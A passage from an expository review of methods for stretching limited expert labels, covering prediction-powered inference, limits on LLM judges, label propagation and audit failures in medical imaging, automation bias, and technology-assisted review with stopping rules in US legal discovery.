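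The advantage over a plain random audit may be small. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) reran the original experiment on a post-election survey and found that a constant probability gave slightly narrower intervals than the mixture. Two more real datasets and an artificial one gave similar results.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, found more benefit, but only when they used earlier audits to estimate how unpredictable the human label was for each kind of case. On artificial data, this saved about 10% of human labels compared with auditing every case with the same probability. Model uncertainty is evidently a poor guide to which human labels are hard to predict. Choosing cases on which the language models were undecided saved almost nothing,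 and choosing those on which they disagreed with each other was clearly worse than using a constant probability.

### Audits that may stop at any time

If a specialist checks a 95% confidence interval after each batch of notes and stops when it looks good enough, the interval no longer has a 95% chance of containing the true value, because each check is another chance to stop on a fluke. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so she can stop after any batch and the guarantee still holds.

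Gao and colleagues build their interval from imaginary bets. For each candidate value of the share of reactions, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets against that value on each new note, at odds that would be fair if the value were correct. If it is correct, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning the dollar into 20 is at most 5%. A candidate is ruled out once the gambler betting against it has 20 dollars, and the interval consists of the candidates that remain.

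One study estimated how often a large language model agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. Its method needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. On collections of political articles and misinformation, it needed 15% and 17% fewer labels for the same width.

Keeping the freedom to stop at any point requires many more labels, though. At an agreement rate of about 62%, an ordinary interval of the same width takes only about 360 random labels and no model, if the auditor fixes the number in advance and sticks to it. A hospital that knows how precise an answer it needs would usually do better to plan its audit this way.

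### A limit on what a judge can save

Developers who use one language model to judge another can correct the judge's grades with a small set of expert labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the judge is no better than the model it grades, this method can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

Suppose the evaluated model gets a share *b* of answers right, and the judge's verdicts match the expert's on a share between 50% and *b*. Then ρ² is at most one half, and 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most 2. Dorner and colleagues also prove that, for right-or-wrong verdicts and randomly chosen expert labels, no unbiased method can do better than prediction-powered inference with the best λ.

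Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge's verdict is also right on 900. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 100 correct ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and each expert label counts as much as 1.8 labels would without the judge. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 correct ones, ρ² is only 0.20 and each label counts as much as 1.25. The gain is limited because the judge makes as many mistakes as the model it is grading, so its verdicts contain about as much noise as information about the model's mistakes.

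In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the multiplier was usually well below 2. With simple verdicts, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one. When the judge gave probabilities, the multiplier also slightly exceeded 2 for a model that was 5% less accurate than the judge. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model can in principle save up to three quarters of the labels.

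A judge that often agrees with experts still isn't safe to use uncorrected. If it agrees with them on 85% of answers, its estimate of a model's score can be off by up to 15 points in either direction. It can also rank a better model below a worse one, because when the better model corrects a mistake that the judge also makes, the judge counts the correction as an error. Dorner and colleagues showed this by having GPT-4 grade versions of Claude with more and more of its wrong answers corrected.

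This limit would apply if the hospital used a second model to help audit its rule. Unless the second model is more accurate than the rule, 300 audit labels combined with its judgments can be no more useful than 600 labels alone. The gain can exceed a factor of 2 when the hospital estimates how common reactions are, as it did above, because the hospital isn't then grading a model at least as good as its judge.

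The theorem concerns unbiased estimates of a score, so it doesn't limit how much propagated labels can help as training data. A classifier can average out many errors in its training labels, and the total doesn't need to be right. The theorem also doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when experts choose cases by a better method than random sampling, although dividing the cases into groups first rarely gave more than a twofold gain in the tests.

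### Savings in practice

Machine translation is a good test case because people have graded thousands of translations that automatic metrics have also scored. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) computed how much human grading each metric could save when comparing two translation systems to find the better one. The saving is the squared correlation between the metric's score differences and the human score differences. The best metric saved about 15.5% for English to German, 13.5% for English to Russian and 9% for Chinese to English. BLEU, a widely used older metric that counts matching words, saved between 1% and 2% for the first two language pairs.

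The savings are small partly because comparing two systems is harder than grading one. A metric may give low scores to both translations of a difficult sentence, but this doesn't help to tell the systems apart. For English to German, the average correlation was 0.33 for single scores and 0.23 for differences.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi also found that the usual significance test fails when there are very few human labels. In simulations with 20 labels, a test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so up to 12% of the time, because the software estimates both λ and the variance from the same few labels and underestimates the uncertainty. A version of the test that randomly flips the signs of the differences stayed close to 5%. The hospital should be wary of the usual test even with 300 audit notes, since only about nine contain an error.

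*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* rearranges the formulas to calculate how many expert labels a study will need. For yes-or-no labels, the calculation requires only the share of positives and the model's error rates. The table shows the paper's three medical examples, each with the best of three predictors.

| Quantity to estimate | ρ² | Labels needed, experts alone | Labels needed, with predictions |
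|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the shares of two pancreatic cell types | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
| Average blood pressure | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | under 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

The cell-type predictions were almost perfect, and the saving would have been far larger if the pool had contained more than 500 unlabelled cells. In simulations, the benefit of a larger pool levelled off once the pool was 10 to 20 times the size of the labelled set.

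### Rare classes

The melanoma result is the most relevant to rare findings such as drug reactions. The classifier had an AUC of 83% but saved only 38 of 1,334 labels. Only 1.8% of the images showed a melanoma, and at that rate most positives from even a decent classifier are false alarms. The hospital's rule would have the same problem at a clinic where only 1% of notes record a reaction. With the same recall and false-positive rate, ρ² would fall from 0.52 to 0.22 and the multiplier from 2.1 to 1.3.

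An average also doesn't show which cases are wrong. If the 100 missed reactions are all bleeding on the new blood thinner, the elusion test still finds about three reactions in 300 notes, the same number as if the misses were scattered. But the specialist who read those three notes can see that they all involve the blood thinner. Only a fifth of all reactions involve that drug, so the chance of this happening with scattered misses is under 1%. That would be a strong reason to search for the drug by name.

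### Subgroups

A 5% guarantee for the whole hospital allows 500 errors, and all of them could be on one ward. One remedy is to estimate each ward separately, but 300 audit notes split across 20 wards of equal size leave only 15 per ward. The correction for a single ward then has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the 5% it is meant to measure.

A single correction for all the wards would be precise but wrong for most of them, because the rule may mark too many notes on the ward with the "Allergies and reactions" heading and too few elsewhere. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) proposes a compromise. For each group, such as a ward, the method uses the labels from all the other groups to estimate how the model's scores translate into human judgments. It then applies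 that translation to the group and corrects the result with the group's own few labels. If the groups are unlike each other, the intervals get wider but remain valid.

They also prove that, with enough labels, this improves on the best choice of λ only if the relation between scores and judgments is curved. Stretching or shifting the scores adds nothing, because λ already does that. A yes-or-no label has only two values, and converting them to any other two values is just a stretch and a shift. The hospital would therefore have to keep the rule's scores to gain anything from sharing labels between wards.

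### Disagreement among experts

All these methods take the expert's label as the truth. Gao, Hu and colleagues assume that human labels contain no noise, and Emmenegger and colleagues average several people's ratings and treat the average as exact. When experts disagree, an interval describes how closely the labels match one specialist's judgments, and a second specialist's judgments of the same notes might produce a different interval.

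A model's probabilities may help show where people disagree. Wang and Li had five human judgments for each news sentence. Among sentences that a model classified as factual, and among those it classified as opinion, more of the five people agreed when the model was more confident. There was no such pattern for sentences it classified as mixed, where disagreement would matter most.

The expert's small error rates matter most in the elusion test. If she wrongly sees a reaction in 1% of ordinary notes, she will report about three reactions in 300 discarded notes even if the rule missed none. A colleague can reread those three notes in ten minutes. Any reactions she overlooked would be among the other 297, and finding them would require rereading all of those too.

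## How far have expert labels been extended in medicine?

Radiologists' labels on 1,000 written reports helped train software that can label 190,000 others. Experts' corrections on about 400 CT scans helped produce organ outlines for more than 8,000. Both projects also used existing labels. Hand-written rules had already labelled the reports, and public datasets already contained many organ outlines. Results are much weaker for tumours, small lesions and unusual patients.

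### Chest X-ray labels from written reports

*CheXpert* (2019) introduced a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. Software labelled the images by searching their accompanying reports for 14 observations, such as pneumonia or a fracture, using rules to recognise negation and doubt. Radiologists read images from only 700 studies, which were used to choose and test the classifiers.

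Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, used a few expert labels to improve on the rules:

1. They trained a language model on the rules' labels for 190,460 reports, keeping some back for validation.
2. Two radiologists labelled 1,000 other reports and settled their disagreements.
3. Translation software turned these reports into German and back, which gave a reworded copy of each with the same labels.
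4. The model trained further on both versions, with a quarter of the 1,000 reports held back to decide when to stop.

They tested the result on 687 reports from another collection, MIMIC-CXR. Radiologists had also labelled these reports. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the 14 observations.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Linear probes on a general language model, expert labels only | 28.6–39.6 |
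| Same model, all weights trained, expert labels only | 70.5 |
| Rules | 74.3 |
| Same model, rules' labels only | 75.5 |
| Best model with expert labels only | 77.0 |
| CheXbert (rules' labels, then expert labels) | 79.8 |
| A second radiologist | 80.5 |

The probes did badly, so 1,000 labels were far too few when the representation stayed fixed. The model trained only on the rules' labels did slightly better than the rules, though the difference could be chance. It recognised the misspelling "cariomegaly", and it correctly marked fracture as absent in "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", where the rules had marked it as present. Adding the 190,460 rule-made labels to the expert ones raised the score by about three points.

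The gains varied by finding. The score for pneumonia rose from 68 to 84, but the score for lung lesions stayed near 66.

*CLEAR* (2025) rechecked the expert labels for the MIMIC-CXR test reports. GPT-4o labelled the reports, and a radiologist then relabelled from scratch those where its labels differed from the original ones on one to five conditions. Finalising 550 reports took about a month. This procedure can't find mistakes that GPT-4o and the original radiologists both made.

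### Collapsed lungs with and without chest drains

ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, also takes its labels from reports. One label is pneumothorax, a lung collapsed by air in the space around it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a classifier trained on this collection. The classifier's AUC for pneumothorax was 87%, close to the published result for the same design.

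A radiologist looked through the classifier's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. The radiologist then marked each pneumothorax in the test set as drained or not.

| Pneumothorax cases | Share of cases | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 94% | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 77% | 60% |

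The classifier did worst on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who most needed a diagnosis because the condition can kill if left untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The overall AUC did not reflect this because four in five cases had already been treated. More labels from the same source would have had much the same mix of treated and untreated cases.

This is an example of the concentrated errors described earlier, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found others. A hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 99.4% caught 98% of all fractures but only 90% of subtle ones. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, the existing "abnormal" labels covered only 60% of the degenerative joint disease that a radiologist found on review. The researchers suspect that radiologists leave unimportant findings out of their reports, so labels taken from clinical practice will often have such gaps.

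They also tried to find the drain problem without drain labels by clustering the pneumothorax images according to their representations. Drains appeared in 17% of the cluster with the highest error rate and 84% of the cluster with the lowest, which would have given an auditor a strong hint. On the bone and joint X-rays, the same method found almost nothing. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its labels, such as how a machine acquired the image, so a weakness linked to that variation may not form a cluster.

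Pneumothorax classifiers had also performed differently for men and women, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced this difference to the drains, which were not equally common in the two groups. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the data by drain. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models, which handle both images and text, can still fail on particular findings despite good average accuracy.

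### Organ outlines in CT scans

Outlining one organ in a CT scan takes a trained annotator 30 to 60 minutes. In *AbdomenAtlas-8K*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) outlined eight organs and blood vessels in 8,448 scans, and a senior radiologist needed to correct only about 400 of them.

They first trained models on 2,100 scans from public datasets, each of which already had outlines for some organs. Three networks of different designs then drafted outlines for every scan. For each small block of the scan (a voxel), software added up three warning signs:

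- **Inconsistency:** the networks gave different probabilities for an organ.
- **Uncertainty:** the probabilities had high entropy.
- **Overlap:** the drafts assigned the same voxel to two organs.

The radiologist corrected the 5% of scans with the highest totals. The networks then trained on the corrections, and the cycle repeated until the top-ranked scans needed no changes. On 1,000 scans from Johns Hopkins Hospital with radiologists' outlines, the warning signs caught 93% of the drafts' errors on average, but only 74% for the liver.

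Qu and colleagues say their work was 533 times faster than the usual method, taking three weeks instead of an estimated 1,600. Correcting a draft took about 15 minutes instead of eight hours, a 32-fold speedup. The rest of the speedup comes from leaving about 95% of the scans uncorrected. The three weeks do not include the final check, in which two junior radiologists looked through every scan and changed 55. Even at one minute per scan, one pass would take nearly 18 working days, more than the 12.5 days spent on corrections.

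*AbdomenAtlas* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 25 structures in 15,214 scans with a team of ten radiologists. In the final review, the senior radiologists changed the labels in only about 100 scans per structure.

In *Label Critic*, Bassi, Wu and colleagues (2024) checked the drafts separately by comparing a development version of the collection with a later release. They gathered 1,450 outlines from organs where the two versions differed substantially. Half of the outlines were wrong, and 1,040 of the 1,450 were of the aorta. Models often mislabel the arch at the top of the aorta, a mistake that even a non-expert can see. The team also found 133 aorta errors in the Johns Hopkins outlines, which radiologists had drawn by hand. The radiologists had left out the arch because it lay outside the region they were working on. Disagreement between networks can't reveal a mistake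 that they all make, nor can a human reference with the same gap.

Tumours are harder for the models to outline than organs. An organ is nearly always present and in roughly the same place, so a draft is usually close to right, but with tumours the main difficulty is telling whether there is one at all. The models also drafted 51,852 tumour outlines, but most of the scans had no pathology report or expert outline to check them against. Qu and colleagues therefore ran the models on 392 scans known to be free of tumours. The models marked kidney tumours in 37 of them (9.4%), 161 false tumours in all.

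### Few labels and medical foundation models

Recent work relies more on *foundation models*, large models pretrained on many medical images. Their representations can serve as the starting point for many tasks, so each new task should need fewer expert labels.

The smallest seed sets come from pathology, where experts examine thin slices of tissue. *GloPath* presents a model for glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units. To detect scarred glomeruli, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's representations, using one to 100 labelled examples per class. A classifier trained on one scarred and one healthy example scored 79%. GloPath's lead over the other models was largest with the fewest labels.

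Rare cancers are a harder test, because even a large hospital may have only a few examples. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tests models on sarcomas (cancers of bone and soft tissue) and the conditions that resemble them, using one, two, four, six or eight slides per diagnosis. TITAN, which represents a whole slide at once, did well with a single slide per diagnosis. Models that represent small patches of a slide did poorly with the fewest slides, but some caught up quickly as slides were added. All the foundation models beat an older general-purpose image network.

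Every model did better when the training slides came from the same type of scanner as the test slides. The models' representations evidently encode the scanner as well as the disease, so a pathologist's label is less useful at a hospital with different equipment.

More labels continue to help beyond the first handful. *Comprehensive Benchmark Dataset for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections* tested TITAN and two similar models on detecting whether breast cancer had spread, using slides of lymph nodes. Performance kept improving as the number of labeled slides per class rose from one to 32, the largest number tested.

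These counts do not include the work of finding the examples. To find examples of a rare sarcoma, a hospital would need to search its archive by diagnosis, which is possible only if earlier pathologists recorded the diagnosis correctly.

Studies of scans usually give the number of labels used as a fraction of those available, instead of as a small count. *A computationally frugal, open-source chest CT foundation model for thoracic disease detection* introduces TANGERINE, a model for lung scans. On one task, finding interstitial lung abnormalities (possible early signs of scarring), TANGERINE with 10% of the labels beat every competing model with all of them. However, TANGERINE had been pretrained on scans from the collection used for that task. On a collection new to it, TANGERINE did about as well as a Google model when both had 10% of the labels, and worse when both had 40%. This suggests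 that a hospital might gain more by pretraining a model on its own unlabelled scans than by adopting one pretrained elsewhere.

A model that needs only a tenth of the labels to beat a competitor might still improve with the rest. To measure that improvement, one has to compare the same model trained with a tenth of the labels and with all of them. *ADFound* makes this comparison for a brain-scan model on two tasks. When the model had to distinguish healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease, cutting the labels to 10% reduced its AUC by 1.9%, while three other models lost 5.0–5.8%. When it only had to distinguish healthy people from those with Alzheimer's, it lost 5.0% and the others lost 8.6–18.6%.

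All these studies classify a whole slide, scan or glomerulus. Finding small lesions within an image takes more labels. In *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained an object detector, pretrained on everyday photographs, to find three kinds of lesion in retinal photographs of people with diabetes. They worked with two ophthalmologists at the National Medical Center in Seoul. The labelled set grew from 81 images to 481 in eight rounds of 50, the most the two doctors could manage.

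Kim and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the images. Random choice was best in the first round, when it raised average precision from 14 to 25. By 431 images, the best rule was to take 70% of each batch from the images with the least confident detections and the rest at random. This rule reached an average precision of 40, but over three runs its lead over random choice was not statistically significant. This fits the cold-start results described earlier. Even with 431 images, the detector found only 41% of the lesions the doctors had marked, and 55% of its marks were correct.

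### How often clinicians disagree

Part of that measured error may come from the doctors. Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026), in *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, asked three senior retina specialists to mark the same kinds of lesion, plus one more, in 51 photographs. On average, 38% of the lesions one specialist marked were marked by neither of the others. Microaneurysms are tiny bulges in blood vessels that are often the first sign of disease. All three specialists agreed on only 10% of them, and they sometimes marked dust on the camera lens as microaneurysms.

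Even when two specialists marked the same small red lesion, they often disagreed about whether it was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. Two of the specialists reviewed such cases together and still couldn't agree.

Each specialist had an F1 score between 38% and 48% when measured against the other two. A model that copied one of them perfectly would get the same score and look poor. More generally, random mistakes in the reference make a model look worse than it is. If a model is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no cases and the reference is independently wrong on 10%, the model will appear to be wrong on 14%.

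The same specialists agreed much more closely when they graded the overall severity of disease by eye. Their agreement was 0.92, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for grades that software calculated from the lesions they marked. A hospital that needs only the grade should therefore ask specialists for it directly, because labeling every lesion takes longer and, at least here, produced less consistent grades.

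### Correcting a model's draft

Many projects now give experts a model's draft to correct. Kim and colleagues compared this with labelling from scratch on 36 images. For each image, one ophthalmologist corrected a draft and the other labelled from scratch, and they swapped roles for half of the images. The drafts saved no measurable time, with a 95% interval from about 7 seconds saved per image to 14 seconds lost.

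The doctors confirmed significantly more lesions with a draft, and nearly all the extra ones were microaneurysms. Kim and colleagues conclude that the drafts helped the doctors notice lesions they would otherwise have missed. That is plausible, but the study had no independent reference to show that the extra lesions were real, and microaneurysms are the lesions specialists agree on least.

Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues also tested drafts on 16 of their images. When the specialists worked from scratch, any two of them agreed on only 16% of the pixels that either had marked. With drafts, they agreed on 71%. Some of the increase may be because two junior specialists had replaced two of the senior ones.

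Most of the agreement between annotators seems to come from the model's draft. About 90% of the final lesions came directly from the model, and the annotators adjusted the outlines of only four of the 448 they kept. They did reject 13 of the 14 cotton-wool spots (pale patches on the retina) the model had drafted. But none of the lesions they added by hand matched one that a colleague had added, so the draft made their labels more alike without making their own judgments more consistent.

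Wrong suggestions can strongly influence radiologists' ratings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

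Experience protected doctors better from the effect of false marks on brain scans in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. The marks cut the share of readings that inexperienced doctors rated as normal from 63% to 23%, but the share for very experienced doctors stayed at 63%.

Labels that an expert makes by correcting a model's drafts are especially risky for testing that model, because any mistakes the expert leaves in place count as correct answers. Qu and colleagues reported that the AbdomenAtlas models agreed with each of two annotators more closely than the annotators agreed with each other, but the annotators had been asked to modify the models' drafts. Two people who change the same draft in different places will each tend to stay closer to it than to each other. Corrected drafts can therefore be used as training data but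 not as an audit sample.

The European guidance *ESR Essentials* suggests a way to notice during routine work that radiologists may have stopped checking a model's outlines. The signs are that the outlines appear to match the radiologists' final versions increasingly well, and the radiologists spend less and less time on corrections, even though the model hasn't changed.

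## How far have expert labels been extended in legal document review?

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, which then searches its own files. Those files may hold a million emails, but a senior lawyer has time to judge only a few thousand. In *technology-assisted review* (TAR), a classifier learns from the documents lawyers have judged and ranks the rest, so people can start with those most likely to be relevant. In eight tests on collections of about 290,000 to 1.1 million documents, the best version of TAR found three quarters of the relevant documents after people had read 4,000 to 18,000 documents.

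In legal document review, the party searching its own files usually labels the training documents and checks the results, even though it may benefit if the search misses a damaging email. The opposing party therefore has good reason to dispute both the labels and the measurement of how well the search worked.

### Twenty percent instead of 75

Before technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers searched by keyword and had little idea how much they missed. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested a search system holding just under 40,000 documents used to defend a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote requests, and two paralegals turned them into keyword searches and revised each search until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

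Blair and Maron then took random samples from parts of the remaining collection that seemed likely to contain more relevant documents, and the lawyers judged them without knowing where they came from. Over 40 requests, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. The recall figure is an upper limit because the samples didn't cover the whole collection.

The lawyers had seen only the documents they retrieved, and four in five of those were relevant, so nothing looked wrong. The documents they missed used words other than their search terms. People critical of an accident called it an accident, while those who might be to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation". A keyword search was therefore likely to miss documents from some of the most important witnesses. Finding this out took six months and almost half a million dollars, which few litigants would spend on checking a search.

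### From a fixed training set to continuous learning

In 2014, Cormack and Grossman, in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, compared three ways of using lawyers' labels:

- **Simple passive learning.** Reviewers label a random sample, a classifier trains on it, and reviewers then read the documents it ranks highest.
- **Simple active learning.** Reviewers label some results of a keyword search. The software then picks the documents it is least sure about for labelling (uncertainty sampling) until more training no longer seems worthwhile, and reviewers read the top of the final ranking.
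- **Continuous active learning (CAL).** Training never stops. Reviewers start from a keyword search, then read the 1,000 highest-ranked documents. The classifier retrains on every label so far and ranks the rest again, and the cycle repeats until the reviewers have found enough.

Cormack and Grossman simulated the reviewer with labels from earlier reviews, including the mistaken ones. The table shows how many thousands of documents the reviewer had to read, including those used for training, to reach 75% recall. For the two simple methods, "best" means the training set size that was best in hindsight.

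| Request | Share relevant | CAL | Active, best | Active, 2,000 training documents | Passive, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 237 | 56 |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 34 | 26 |
| Financial forecasts | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 43 | 99 |
| Fantasy football | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 55 | 35 |
| Regulator's request A | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 210 | 85 |
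| Regulator's request B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 119 | 20 |
| Subpoena C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Regulator's request D | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 60 | 37 |

With the right amount of training, simple active learning was nearly as good as continuous active learning (CAL). But nobody knows the right amount beforehand, and a poor guess could increase the work thirtyfold. Training on randomly chosen documents required roughly 2 to 16 times as much reading as CAL.

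Relevant documents are so rare in these collections that random samples contain very few. When Cormack and Grossman started CAL on the forecasts request with 1,000 random documents, only two were relevant, and the reviewer had to read 637,000 documents instead of 6,000. Starting with results from a crude keyword search avoided this, even though only about 3% of them were relevant.

CAL is efficient partly because most of the documents it has reviewers read are relevant. The accounting request had 9,514 relevant documents, so even a perfect ranking would have required reading about 7,100 to find three quarters of them. CAL required reading 11,000. CAL therefore saves little reading when a large share of the collection is relevant.

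### Disputes over the comparisons

Courts have relied mainly on an earlier comparison, *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), which used results from TREC, a series of public tests of search methods run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to a court filing quoted by Grossman and Cormack, people reading every document found between 25% and 80% of the relevant ones, while technology-assisted review (TAR) found between 67% and 86%. TAR's precision was also high, at 67–88%, though at most 1.5% of the emails were relevant to any one request.

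Those figures came from only two TAR methods, one using hand-built rules and the other an early form of CAL. Cormack and Grossman themselves complained in 2014 that vendors cited the study to sell tools that worked differently. In a debate republished by ComplexDiscovery, critics said they knew of no later study that compared the quality of TAR with that of human review. Cormack replied that the critics had given a false impression that no legitimate research existed.

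The researchers also had a stake in the outcome. Grossman was a coordinator of the TREC legal tests, Cormack's team took part in them, and Grossman and Cormack invented CAL together. In the 2014 simulations, the reviewer's labels for the four TREC requests came from earlier submissions by Cormack's team. TREC's separate sample decided the final score, which limits the problem. For the other four requests, the reference was the set of documents the parties had handed over, so relevant documents that nobody had found didn't count as missed.

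A second dispute was about what human review adds after the software has made its selection. In 2020, Robert Keeling and colleagues reported that it raised the precision of a TAR selection from 80.7% to 96.4% and lowered recall by less than three points. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, found an error in the calculation. The corrected precision was 89.3%, and recall fell from 75% to 71.7%. Keeling's team accepted the correction but maintained that software and people together were more precise than software alone. That is true, but the reviewers also discarded relevant documents, as reviewers did on a larger scale in a 2026 study.

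### Acceptance in court

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis* (2012), a discrimination suit involving about three million emails, Judge Andrew Peck in New York became the first American judge to approve TAR in a published opinion. The employer had agreed to show the plaintiffs its training documents, including the irrelevant ones. Parties normally don't have to hand over irrelevant documents, so this was a large concession. It let the plaintiffs see whether the employer was teaching the software to overlook evidence.

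In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck treated a party's right to use TAR as settled. Citing the 2014 comparison, he noted that the first training documents matter much less with CAL because later labels soon outnumber them. This gave opposing parties less reason to inspect the training set and more reason to ask for a test of the result.

Grossman designed an influential test of document review for *In re Broiler Chicken* (2018), a price-fixing case in which the court had appointed her as a special master to help manage the dispute. Without knowing the earlier classifications, an expert relabels 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software excluded and no one read. The opposing party sees the results.

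Suppose reviewers marked 50,000 documents relevant and 150,000 irrelevant, and the software excluded 800,000. The expert finds 400, 20 and 10 relevant documents in the three samples. Scaled up, these counts give an estimated 40,000 relevant documents that reviewers found, 6,000 that they rejected and 4,000 that they never read, so recall is 40,000 out of 50,000, or 80%. An elusion test, in which the expert checks only unread documents and the reviewers' decisions are taken as correct, would have given 50,000 out of 54,000, or 93%.

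### When may a review stop?

Cormack and Grossman regard when to stop reviewing as a legal decision. American rules require a search proportionate to what is at stake, and with continuous active learning (CAL) a judge can see how rare relevant documents have become and what the next batch would cost. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, also wanted a statistical guarantee. They say the lack of one has kept continuous methods out of some legal work, including work under the model agreement of the US Justice Department's antitrust division.

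A common rule is to label a random sample in advance and stop the review once reviewers have found, say, half of the sample's relevant documents. Lewis and colleagues show that this rule stops the review too early on average. If the sample has ten relevant documents, reviewers will on average have found only 5/11, or about 45%, of all relevant documents when they reach the fifth.

Repeated elusion tests have a similar flaw. Suppose 1% of the unread documents are relevant, and the party may stop reviewing if a random sample of 100 contains none of them. The party will pass a single test 37% of the time. If it reviews more documents and tests again after each failure, but the unread pile stays about 1% relevant, it has a 90% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

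Their solution is to fix the stopping point in advance. If the sample has *r* relevant documents and the target recall is *t*, the review continues until it has found *j* of them, where *j* is the smallest number for which

Σ C(*r*, *k*) *t*ᵏ(1 − *t*)^(*r*−*k*) ≥ 0.95, summed from *k* = 0 to *j* − 1

and C(*r*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* documents from *r*. A review that had not yet reached the target would have found *j* or more of the sample at most 5% of the time. For 80% recall, this means finding 14 out of 14, 28 out of 30 or 135 out of 158.

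The smallest sample can require the most reading, because the review has to continue until it finds the last stray document. In one test with 14 relevant documents in the sample, the worst of 100 runs took 152,324 document readings in a collection of about 161,000. In another test, the worst run with 14 relevant documents took 14 times as much reading as the worst run with 30. But finding more relevant documents for the sample is hard when they are rare. If 1% of a collection is relevant, finding 30 takes about 3,000 random documents, and at 0.25% it takes about 12,000.

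Exceeding the target is also unwelcome because a party that would prefer to hand over nothing, but must hand over 80%, doesn't want to hand over 90%. The guarantee doesn't remove this conflict of interest, because it depends on the sample labels being correct, and the searching party normally provides them.

Rules of thumb for when to stop a review may be good enough for many lawsuits, even without a guarantee. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) proposed two that were accurate across a range of recall targets and considerably reduced the cost of review. Such rules are harder to defend than rules with a guarantee when an opponent argues that a particular review was an exception.

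### Language models as reviewers

Language models can classify documents without training labels. *Beyond the Bar*, a 2024 preprint, points out that senior lawyers already write detailed instructions for human reviewers, and that a model can take similar instructions as its prompt. The expert then conveys her judgment mainly through the prompt, and her labels are needed to test the model's decisions.

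The law firm Redgrave published the most closely examined trial in June 2026. It used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. To count as relevant, a document had to bear on whether the company had complied with federal rules, which is a difficult legal standard. One lawyer spent about 18 hours on a review with aiR, Relativity's language model tool, while a team of 24 people spent 1,123 hours on a conventional review with active learning. An expert then labelled 1,000 random documents and found 73 relevant.

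Keeling, in *Results Are In*, an account on Relativity's website, reports 88% recall for the language model and 64% for the team, with precision of 29% and 39%. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, object that the team's documents had to pass two tests, the software's ranking and a contract lawyer's reading, while the model's had to pass only one. They recalculated recall with the same party making the final decision in both reviews:

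| Final decision | Language model | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| Software | 87.7% | 97.2% |

The top row is persuasive because the contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no ranking could have brought recall much above 66%. The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks because it seems to count all 34,409 documents the software showed the reviewers. Those made up 76% of the collection, and more than 90% of them were irrelevant. Cormack and Grossman accept that such a review would probably cost too much.

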